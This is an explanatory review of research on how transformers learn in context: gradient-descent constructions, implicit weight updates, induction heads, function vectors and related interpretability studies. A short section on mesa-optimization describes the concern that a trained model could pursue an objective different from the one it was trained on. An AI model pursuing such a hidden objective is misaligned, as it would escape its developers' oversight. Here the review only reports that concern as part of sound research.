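Most of the work on this idea uses linear functions, because the methods for learning them are simple and well understood. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch on prompts made of numbers. Each prompt used a new list of 20 hidden weights, and the transformer had to predict the output for a new input.

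The best method for this problem is least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error. It recovers the hidden weights exactly from 20 examples. With 20 examples, the transformer's error was 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero would score about 1, and it fell to 0.0006 with 40. Memorisation can't explain this, because even the best of the 32 million lists of weights the transformer had seen in training would have given an error of about 0.2. The transformer must have learned some procedure for estimating weights from examples, though the error alone doesn't show which one.

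### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can carry out a gradient step. For a starting weight of 0 and a new input $x_q$, the prediction after one step can be bracketed in two ways:

$$\Big(\eta\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\,x_q \;=\; \sum_i (\eta\, y_i)\,(x_i\, x_q).$$

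The left side computes the new weight and then applies it to the new input. The right side compares the new input with each demonstration's input, then adds up the demonstrations' outputs in proportion to the match. An attention head does the calculation on the right if it omits the softmax, the step that turns match scores into shares, which makes it a linear attention head. Its keys are the $x_i$, its query is $x_q$, and it copies $\eta y_i$ from each demonstration.

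For the two pairs above, the attention sum is 0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6, the same as after the gradient step. With a rate of 0.1, both calculations give 3. The attention layer produces the answer that the new weight would give without ever computing that weight.

More layers can take more gradient steps. Each layer also subtracts its step's predictions for the demonstrations from their outputs, and the next layer works with what remains. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step predicts 1 and 2 for the demonstrations whose outputs are 2 and 4, which leaves 1 and 2. The second layer then adds 0.1 × (1×1×3 + 2×2×3) = 1.5 to the prediction for the query and brings it to 4.5, as a second gradient step would.

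This construction needs each token to contain both an input and its output, but an ordinary prompt puts them in separate tokens. An earlier attention layer can combine them by copying one into the other's token. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on separate tokens, it performed like one gradient step rather than two. Its first layer began to combine neighbouring tokens just before its error dropped.

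In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) independently found a more elaborate construction that uses several layers, including MLPs, to take a gradient step on one demonstration. They also constructed a transformer that updates the exact ridge regression solution to include one more demonstration. These constructions prove that weights exist for at least two different algorithms, but whether training finds either of them is an empirical question.

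### What trained networks compute

In the simplest case, models do learn to perform a step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers of linear attention on regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples. The layers' predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step at the best learning rate. After a correction for scale, the trained weights were also close enough to the weights constructed to perform this step that the average of the two sets performed equally well. Both the trained layers and the gradient step became much less accurate on inputs larger than those in training, because a learning rate that suits small inputs overshoots on large ones.

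This is about as direct as such evidence gets, but a single layer of linear attention can implement few other methods. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a gradient step is the best method available to such a layer, so any training that worked well would probably have produced it.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. They matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step. This helps when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because no single learning rate then suits every direction. To match a five-layer network, the researchers had to tune a learning rate and one further number for each layer. The match was worse with standard softmax attention.

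Akyürek and colleagues trained more conventional transformers, with softmax attention and MLPs, on problems with eight inputs. What these computed depended on their depth:

| Layers | Closest method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, but the match was poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

The poor match in the first row may have occurred because the prompts put inputs and outputs in separate tokens. One layer can't pair each input with its output and then compare the pairs with the new input. With noisy data, the larger transformers followed ridge regression with the regularization strength that is optimal for that amount of noise, as the Bayesian account predicts.

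The researchers also looked for intermediate results inside the trained transformers by training small networks, called probes, to read particular quantities from the activations. One was $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which is 10 in the example with two pairs. Probes could read this sum from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. That order is consistent with gradient descent, but also with the least-squares formula, which divides the same sum by $\sum_i x_i^2$ to get 10/5 = 2.

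### Mesa-optimization

A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that runs an optimization algorithm of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term and called the algorithm that trained the model the base optimizer. A trained network need not be a mesa-optimizer. Training gives an image classifier a low error, for instance, but the classifier doesn't usually search for anything when it labels a picture. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that a mesa-optimizer might pursue a different objective from the one used to train it.

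The transformers described so far had trained on regression prompts, so learning from examples was what the training demanded. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, asked whether next-token prediction would also produce a mesa-optimizer. They used sequences in which each item $s_t$ is a list of numbers, and a hidden rule turns each item into the next. In the simplest case, the rule is multiplication by a matrix, which differs from sequence to sequence. The hypothesis was that the transformer estimates this matrix as it reads, by reducing

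$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the current estimate. Every pair of neighbouring items serves as a demonstration.

When the researchers supplied the items already paired, a single layer of linear attention again learned one gradient step almost exactly. Standard transformers received the items one at a time and learned to pair them. After training, a probe could recover the previous item from the first layer's output almost perfectly.

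The deeper networks seem to have learned something more efficient than repeated gradient steps. The researchers had worked out an algorithm in which the layers first rescale the current input, so that a single gradient step then gets close to the solution. In the example with two pairs, the layers divide the new input of 3 by $\sum_i x_i^2 = 5$, which gives 0.6. With a learning rate of 1, the attention sum is then 2×1×0.6 + 4×2×0.6 = 6, with no need to find a suitable rate. When each input is a list of numbers, the layers multiply by the inverse of a matrix instead of dividing, and successive layers can approximate that inverse.

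Probes of trained networks found that the rescaled inputs and the prediction both improved from layer to layer. As sequences got longer, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers also fell in almost the same way as the errors of three and seven steps of the algorithm. This match is more convincing than the one with GD++, because the researchers tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformer. But the networks seem to have improved the prediction and the rescaling together, so "gradient descent" describes them only loosely.

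The results also distinguish this mechanism from an induction head. Both begin with a layer that copies the previous item, but an induction head's matching step requires the sharp focus of softmax. When von Oswald and colleagues replaced later attention layers with linear ones, one at a time, performance hardly changed as long as the items contained enough numbers. The first layer could not be replaced this way.

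The pairing step may also explain why the first few examples in a prompt sometimes increase a language model's error. The researchers saw the same effect when they gave their trained transformers ordinary regression prompts of the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$. The error rose with the first few examples and eventually fell as more were added. The transformers had learned to pair all neighbouring items, so they also treated $y_1$ as an input with $x_2$ as its output. With $n$ examples, this creates $n-1$ false demonstrations.

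These transformers are mesa-optimizers under the 2019 definition, but their objective is just the prediction error on the sequence so far. Their training data also came from rules that regression handles well, sometimes after a transformation of the inputs. Text contains many other kinds of regularity, so such an algorithm may be less useful in a language model.

### Objections from a language model

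In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) object that researchers had conflated the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on some task with the claim that language models trained on ordinary text do so whenever they learn from a prompt. The constructions and the regression experiments support the first claim, but Shen and colleagues argue that these results offer little support for the second.

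Their first objection is that the networks in the 2022 papers were trained on the same kind of task they were tested on. The 2023 experiments partly address this, since those networks only had to predict the next item, but the sequences still came from a few simple families of rules.

The second objection is that real models' weights don't match the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, in which the matrices that compute queries and keys are almost entirely zeros. At the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of their entries would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. This rules out the construction's exact matrices but not its algorithm, because if the model stores the same numbers in a different coordinate system, the same calculation needs matrices with few or no zeros. Von Oswald and colleagues also note that only certain products of the matrices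 have to match.

A related problem, which is harder to dismiss, is that the construction divides the learning rate by the number of demonstrations. Shen and colleagues ask how fixed weights could supply the right rate for every prompt, since a language model has to handle one demonstration or fifty. In the example, adding a third pair, (3, 6), while keeping the rate at 0.2 raises the attention sum to 0.2 × (6 + 24 + 54) = 16.8, although the answer is still 6. Softmax attention might solve this because it averages instead of adding, but the simple proof doesn't apply to it.

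The third objection is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on the whole set does not, because it only adds up their contributions. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight demonstrations from a news classification task in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably.

One reply is that gradient descent can also take the examples one at a time, as in the construction by Akyürek and colleagues, so their order can matter. Suppose the demonstrations are the conflicting pairs (1, 2) and (1, 4), the weight starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first pair moves the weight to 1 and the second moves it to 2.5. In the reverse order, the weight goes to 2 and stays there. With the consistent pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the order makes no difference.

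Shen and colleagues tested this reply by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with two such methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam. In-context learning was still significantly more sensitive to order than either method. This weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, because the methods changed the language model's own weights, whereas the theory concerns a small model inside the activations. In a language model, each demonstration can also draw only on earlier ones. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that stacking their one-step layers under this restriction gives a distorted form of gradient descent, which would also depend on order. Nobody can say how strongly without knowing what the small model is.

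Shen and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B's predictions after fine-tuning on up to eight demonstrations with its predictions when the same demonstrations were in its prompt. They compared accuracy and the ten most likely next tokens on four classification datasets. Reordering the demonstrations in the prompt changed the predictions much less than replacing the prompt with fine-tuning did. On the news task, the fine-tuned model was right 42% of the time with eight demonstrations. It needed 512 to reach 69%, which was comparable to in-context learning with far fewer.

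This is good evidence against the claim that a prompt has the same effect as ordinary fine-tuning, and it agrees with the differences Ghosh and colleagues found on invented grammars. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent on a small internal model, because the fine-tuning went through the demonstrations 200 times, while a forward pass has room for about one step per layer. Shen and colleagues also tried adjusting only part of a single layer, in case the small model was there, but they could not search everywhere it might be. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

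### The prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, connect prompts to weight changes in a way that doesn't depend on linear attention or on any particular task. Their result concerns an attention layer followed by an MLP. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output at the last position without the demonstrations, $a_D$ its output with them, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the MLP. Then

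$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_D, \qquad \text{where} \quad \Delta W = \frac{W\,(a_D - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

So the MLP would produce the same output if someone deleted the demonstrations and added $\Delta W$ to its weights. $\Delta W$ has rank 1, meaning that its rows are all multiples of the same vector. It is also the smallest change that gives the MLP the right input in this way.

To see why this works, suppose the weight is a single number, 3, and the attention output is 2 without the demonstrations and 5 with them. With the demonstrations, the MLP receives 3 × 5 = 15. The formula changes the weight by 3 × 3 × 2 / 4 = 4.5, and the new weight of 7.5 gives the same result without the demonstrations, since 7.5 × 2 = 15. A change in weight can always match the effect of a different input, provided the original input isn't zero.

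Transformers also carry the attention output past the MLP in the residual stream, so the full version of the result needs a second correction, a vector added at the end of the MLP. Dherin and colleagues checked this version on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. Its layer outputs with the prompt matched those with the altered weights to about one part in a million.

Dherin and colleagues state that the model never computes the weight update $\Delta W$. They call the update "implicit" because it is part of a different calculation that would have given the same output. Their equation holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, which learns nothing useful from demonstrations. The equation therefore can't explain why a trained model learns from its prompt and an untrained one doesn't.

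They also show that if the prompt's tokens arrive one by one, the successive changes to the weights have the form of gradient descent, with a new error function at each step. Again they point out how little this establishes by itself. Any sequence in which $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$ is gradient descent on the function

$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^{\top} W),$$

where $h$ is the learning rate. If a thermometer rises from 3 to 7.5 degrees, its reading $w$ has taken a gradient step on the function $-4.5w$ with a learning rate of 1. The function is worked out from the change, so it can't have guided it.

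Dherin and colleagues think the structure of the steps is what matters. Each step measures how much a new token changes the attention layer's output. For linear attention with suitable weights, the steps add up to the gradient step on squared error from the earlier constructions. They also compared the implicit changes with actual fine-tuning, using a transformer trained on regression. Both reduced the error in similar ways, and their directions were closely aligned. The comparison could have failed, so it is evidence of a resemblance to gradient descent, but it comes from the same narrow setting as the 2022 experiments.

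The implicit change depends on the last token as well as the demonstrations. After the demonstrations about animals and tools, "chisel →" and "trout →" would generally require different changes to the weights. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces a single set of weights that is used for every input. To get closer to fine-tuning, Dherin and colleagues fitted a single change to as many as 100 inputs for the same prompt. In a one-layer transformer, the fitted change also worked well on new inputs, though only as an approximation.

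### Extensions to current architectures

Two later papers bring the equation closer to the transformers that developers use. In December 2025, Innocenti and Achour's *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* extended it to every position in the text, to later layers, and to the usual arrangement of layer normalisation, which rescales the activations before each attention layer and MLP. They tested their version only on small transformers trained on regression.

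*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) covers the designs of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and other language models. Many of these designs lack the added vector that the original result needed, so other weights have to account for the difference. In Gemma, for example, these can be the weights that scale the MLP's output.

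The researchers tested Google's Gemma 3 with a prompt asking for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. They compared the original model, given the prompt, with a version that had altered weights and no prompt. With 32-bit numbers, both versions chose the same token every time. With the less precise 16-bit numbers common in practice, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable way of calculating the weight changes raised this to 100%. The method also worked with an image in the prompt and on another language model, Falcon.

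The equivalence covers anything in a prompt that affects the output, not just examples to learn from. The Mars prompt, for instance, contains no demonstrations. The procedure first runs the original model on the full prompt and records the output of every layer. It then calculates weights that reproduce those outputs, and it repeats this for each new token. The original model has therefore already done the computation that the changed weights are supposed to account for.

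Goldwaser and colleagues also note that infinitely many different changes would give the same output. They prefer rank-1 changes spread over all the layers, partly because these are small and easier to interpret. In theory, changes to the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the entire prompt, even if the original model processed the demonstrations mostly in much earlier layers. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore say that their result doesn't imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

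## Which components carry the ability in large language models?

In language models with up to 7 billion parameters, few-shot accuracy depends mostly on a small set of attention heads that pass on a vector representing the task. Researchers first credited induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The two findings conflicted largely because researchers measured in-context learning differently.

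### The case for induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They didn't measure it mainly with demonstrations. They gave models ordinary text and compared the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

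Here $L_n$ is the average of $-\log p$ for the $n$-th token. The difference is large if the model makes good use of the 450 extra tokens. Olsson and colleagues preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, though they conceded that it can't isolate a particular behaviour.

The difference rose suddenly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

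Two events can coincide without one causing the other, so the researchers also altered the architecture. When they let each key mix the current token with the previous one, so that even a single layer could form an induction head, one-layer models made the same jump, and deeper models made it earlier. They also ablated heads and found that in small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads.

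They had no ablations for their full-scale models, where the evidence was mainly correlational. They pointed out that the jump might occur when a network first learns to combine layers, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. The token-loss difference also settled at about 0.4 in models of many sizes, which did not match Brown and colleagues' earlier finding that larger models gained more from demonstrations.

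### Function vectors

Copying can't supply an answer that isn't in the prompt. After "hot → cold" and "tall → short", the right completion of "early →" is "late", which has not occurred. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that transmit the task itself. For a task such as giving antonyms, their procedure was:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct demonstrations and average each head's output at the last token. The words differ from prompt to prompt, so the average should mostly reflect what the prompts share.
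2. Make new prompts in which the demonstrations' outputs are shuffled, so that "hot" might go with "short".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Do this for every head over many tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect.

If $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt, $y$ the right answer and $\bar a^{\,t}$ the average output of head $a$ for task $t$, the effect of the head is

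$$P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

The function vector for the task is the sum of $\bar a^{\,t}$ over the selected heads. Todd and colleagues used ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. These ten attended mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations.

The researchers then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation.

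| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | With vector | No demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test included only inputs that the model got right with ten proper demonstrations, so the figures measure how much of the model's ability the vector restores. On 34 further tasks without demonstrations, accuracy with the vectors was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x', means", GPT-J produced the antonym of the inserted word 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

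The vector holds more than a list of likely answers. Todd and colleagues converted it into scores for the vocabulary, then built a new vector that matched only the scores of the top 100 words. The new vector scored 58.1% on capital cities, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 4.8% on antonyms, down from 48.2%.

An antonym vector also cannot turn one word's vector into another's by addition alone. If adding $f$ turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", $f$ would have to be zero. Addition does seem to work for some relations. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, found that small transformers learned to get from an item in one category to its counterpart in another by adding a fixed vector, and they saw similar signs in pretrained language models. Function vectors had much less effect when added in the late layers, which suggests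 that they trigger a procedure that later layers carry out.

Some of the vectors can be combined. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the one for giving the capital of the first country, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten demonstrations. The same arithmetic failed for antonyms, where accuracy was 7%, compared with 25% with ten demonstrations.

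Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, independently found a similar effect. According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their method takes the model's whole hidden state at the last arrow instead of selecting heads. The same paper conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of contributions from the demonstrations, much like the average over pairs of states in Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain transformer. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts such a vector as fully formed when inserting it into a prompt without demonstrations works nearly as well as including the demonstrations, and better than using neither. By that standard, GPT-J's function vectors only partly represent the tasks.

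Most of these tasks also rely on knowledge the model already has. A vector can get GPT-J to name capitals because GPT-J already knows them, so these results are mainly evidence about task recognition. To make a model answer "vep" for "chisel", a vector would have to contain the new mapping from tools to "vep".

### Twelve models compared

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested both kinds of head in the same 12 models: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head an induction score, based on how much it attended to the right token in a repeated random sequence, and a function-vector score, based on step 3 above. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 others to test the effect of ablation.

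The researchers compared the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so its top 2% is about 20 heads, and a 15% overlap would be three. The function-vector heads were usually in slightly later layers.

The induction and function-vector scores are still correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Ablating the top 10% of induction heads therefore also removes many heads that carry function vectors. In Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads.

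They then repeated the ablations, but left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when removing induction heads, and vice versa. They removed each head by replacing its output with its average over the tasks, and gave the model ten demonstrations. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random ones, while removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. This gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head had mattered about equally.

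The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because their score measures how much a head helps the model give the right answer after demonstrations, which is close to what few-shot accuracy measures. The induction score measures only where a head attends. Testing on separate tasks ensures that the heads weren't selected for particular answers, but a score based on effects will usually find important heads better than one based on attention. This advantage doesn't explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

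### Induction heads that change function

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads during the training of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising throughout training. Many heads that ended as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

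Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads, the more effective mechanism. This fits the order in which the two appear during training, but some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. A direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function-vector heads still appear. Yin and Steinhardt leave this to future work.

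Alternatively, a head might perform both functions, and its induction score might fall only because its attention became more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely. If function vectors depended on induction, removing the function-vector heads with low induction scores shouldn't do much harm, but it did.

### Why the measures disagree

The ranking reversed when Yin and Steinhardt used the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads, though the two effects became closer as models grew. They attribute most of the contradiction with Olsson and colleagues to the choice of measure, and the rest to the correlation between the scores and the earlier focus on small models.

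A model could show the whole difference in loss that Olsson and colleagues observed between positions 50 and 500 without being able to infer any task from demonstrations. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in twenty is a name that the model could copy at position 500 but not at position 50. If copying raises the probability of such a token from 0.0003 to 0.9, it lowers the loss on that token by about 8. Averaged over all tokens, the reduction is $8/20 = 0.4$, which matches the observed difference.

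Induction heads matter for tasks where copying a sequence gives the right answer. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

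Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found the same dependence in Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompts contained examples of a 14-letter list followed by an exact copy, then a new list to reproduce. Removing induction heads impaired recall more than removing random heads. This is also a few-shot task, so induction heads can matter for learning from demonstrations in fairly large models. Unlike giving antonyms, though, the task calls for copying an answer that is already in the prompt.

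### Models that reuse their layers

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how developers build a model's layers. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues compared three models based on the same 3-billion-parameter design and trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. A "depth-grown" model started with four layers and reached 36 through repeated duplication of its middle layers, after which the copies trained separately. A "looped" model had 28 different layers but ran a block of eight of them twice in each forward pass, so it also applied 36.

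The grown and looped models gained more from context than the ordinary one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grown model's lead over the ordinary model reached about 7% with eight demonstrations. The researchers then ablated heads using Yin and Steinhardt's method, including its exclusions. When they removed many induction heads, few-shot performance on 19 tasks fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. But function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads to few-shot performance in all three models.

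The grown model's history explains part of the difference. Its 12 strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the 12 came from just two. These two were already induction heads before the first duplication, so the procedure spread copies of them through the network.

When the models predicted ordinary text, induction heads mattered more at later positions. At one level of ablation, removing them eventually did more harm, as position increased, than removing function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary model. Which heads matter more can therefore depend on the architecture and the position in the text.

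### Induction over abstract roles

An induction head matches tokens, but a similar process could match the roles that tokens play. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such a process in Llama3-70B. The prompts used random tokens and followed one of two rules, ABA or ABB. An ABA prompt might look like this:

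```
lamp ^ river ^ lamp
coin ^ goose ^ coin
shelf ^ cloud ^
```

The answer is "shelf". No association between the words helps, and "shelf" has not appeared at the end of any earlier line. With two complete examples, the model was right 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues proposed that it uses three kinds of head in turn:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words in each line. At the second "lamp", such a head attends to the first one and passes on its place in the line, so that the vector now represents something like "same as the first word".
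2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the prompt attend to the last word of each complete line and predict that the next word will have the same role.
3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word with that role in the current line, "shelf", and copy it.

To test this, the researchers used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules. The partner of the prompt above would be "river ^ lamp ^ lamp", "goose ^ coin ^ coin" and "cloud ^ shelf ^", where the answer is also "shelf", but because the third word repeats the second. They copied activations from this prompt into the first one. If the activations carried the word "shelf", the answer would not change. If they carried the role "same as the second word", the answer should become "cloud", which neither prompt would give alone.

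With $f$ for the model's score for a word before the copying and $f^*$ for its score afterwards, the effect is

$$s = \big[f^*(\text{cloud}) - f^*(\text{shelf})\big] - \big[f(\text{cloud}) - f(\text{shelf})\big].$$

The effect was concentrated in early layers at the last word of each complete line and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the first two stages require. To locate retrieval heads, the researchers used a partner prompt with the same rule but the last two words swapped. Copying from that prompt transferred the literal word, and the effect appeared in later layers.

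The heads were also necessary for the task. As the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result.

This is strong evidence because the swap produced a specific new answer that the hypothesis had predicted. However, it shows the mechanism for only two simple rules. The symbols were also not fully abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular words. That could help explain why models often handle familiar tokens better than rare ones when the logic is the same.

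### How the three kinds of head are related

Yang and colleagues also gave the heads induction scores and function-vector scores. Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.82 with function-vector scores but only 0.13 with ordinary induction scores. The researchers conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. On this view, a function vector for the prompt above encodes the predicted role, and the head produces that vector by induction over roles.

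Some correlation is expected, because both scores measured the effect of heads on the same ABA and ABB problems. The result identifies where the function vector for these rules comes from, but it doesn't show that a head which transmits "give the antonym" or "translate into French" identifies the task by comparing the positions of words. Those tasks have no repeated words to compare, so the heads would need another way to recognise the relation.

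### A shared space for concepts

Later work looked at what the heads produce together. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues had models name a concept from a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Llama-3.1 70B got 74.6% right with one demonstration and 88.0% with 24.

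From about the middle of the network onwards, the hidden states for different concepts kept nearly the same arrangement relative to one another. Xu and colleagues isolated the directions in the residual stream that carried this arrangement and called them a conceptual subspace. With more demonstrations, the arrangement became more similar across different sets of them.

The researchers then corrupted the descriptions in the demonstrations and restored only the part of the hidden state in this subspace. In the best layer, around layer 40 of 80, this recovered 91% of the lost log-probability of the right answer. It recovered 88% when they corrupted the words instead, and 98% when they corrupted the description that the model had to answer. Restoring a random subspace of the same size recovered much less.

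They could also move a relation between concepts from one context to another. They measured the difference between the model's states for two concepts under one set of demonstrations, rotated it to fit the arrangement under another set, and added it to the model's state there. The model's answer shifted from one concept towards the other, almost as strongly as when the difference came from the same context. The model therefore uses the arrangement, which the arrangement's presence alone would not show.

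In the worst cases, removing the subspace from a single layer reduced the log-probability of the right answer by more than 1, which cuts the probability to roughly a third or less. The model could often still answer, so other directions must carry some of the same information. The method finds only linear structure that persists over many layers.

Attention heads in layers 17 to 40 brought in most of the information from the demonstrations. In later layers, the important heads attended mainly to the new description. The researchers saw comparable effects on four of Todd and colleagues' tasks, and weaker effects in smaller models.

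### Represented but not followed

A vector that can trigger a task when a researcher inserts it into a model may still not control what the model writes. In November 2026, Chen, Zhou and colleagues studied this problem in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*). Their prompts contained either a rule for the answer or evidence to base it on. Many of the rules came from CL-bench, so the study mostly concerns in-context learning in the broad sense.

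To test whether a model represented a rule, researchers changed only the rule's content and recorded how the activations differed. Adding that difference while the model processed the altered prompt restored the original behaviour in 98% of cases on average for rules, and 81% for evidence. The activations therefore contained the information in a form that later layers could use.

The researchers next removed the part of each attention head's output that came from the rule's tokens. The models had always followed the required format, but now did so less than 5% of the time. Only a few tokens in each answer depended on the rule or evidence in this way, such as the one that opens a required format or states a figure. If the contribution was too weak at that point, the model produced a different token.

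Chen and colleagues then took choices that models had got wrong and added the missing contribution back at various strengths. At double strength, this corrected 43.7% of the failures to use evidence, but even at 16 times the normal strength it corrected none of the failures to follow a rule. In a typical rule failure, the wrong choice was about 2 million times as probable as the correct token, compared with about 20 times in a typical evidence failure. Weak transmission from the prompt is therefore a plausible explanation for many factual errors, but the failures to follow rules must have some further cause.

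Extracting a function vector for a task from a model's activations doesn't establish that the model will do the task, because something else in the prompt or the weights may have more influence on the next token.

### Model sizes and tasks

The experiments that intervene on components cover the following models and tasks.

| Study | Largest model with interventions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Small models only | Predicting ordinary text |
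| Todd and colleagues | 70 billion parameters | More than 40 simple tasks, mostly with short answers |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 7 billion | 45 tasks, mostly from the same collection |
| Yang and colleagues | 70 billion | Two rules for repeating a word |
| Xu and colleagues | 70 billion | Naming concepts, and four simple word tasks |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 9 billion | Recalling lists in order |
| Kapl and colleagues | 3 billion | 19 few-shot tasks and ordinary text |
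| Chen and colleagues | 8 billion | Following rules and using evidence |

None of these studies intervened on a model with more than 70 billion parameters or on any of the leading models of 2026, whose weights are mostly not public. The controlled comparison between induction heads and function-vector heads only covers models with up to 7 billion parameters.

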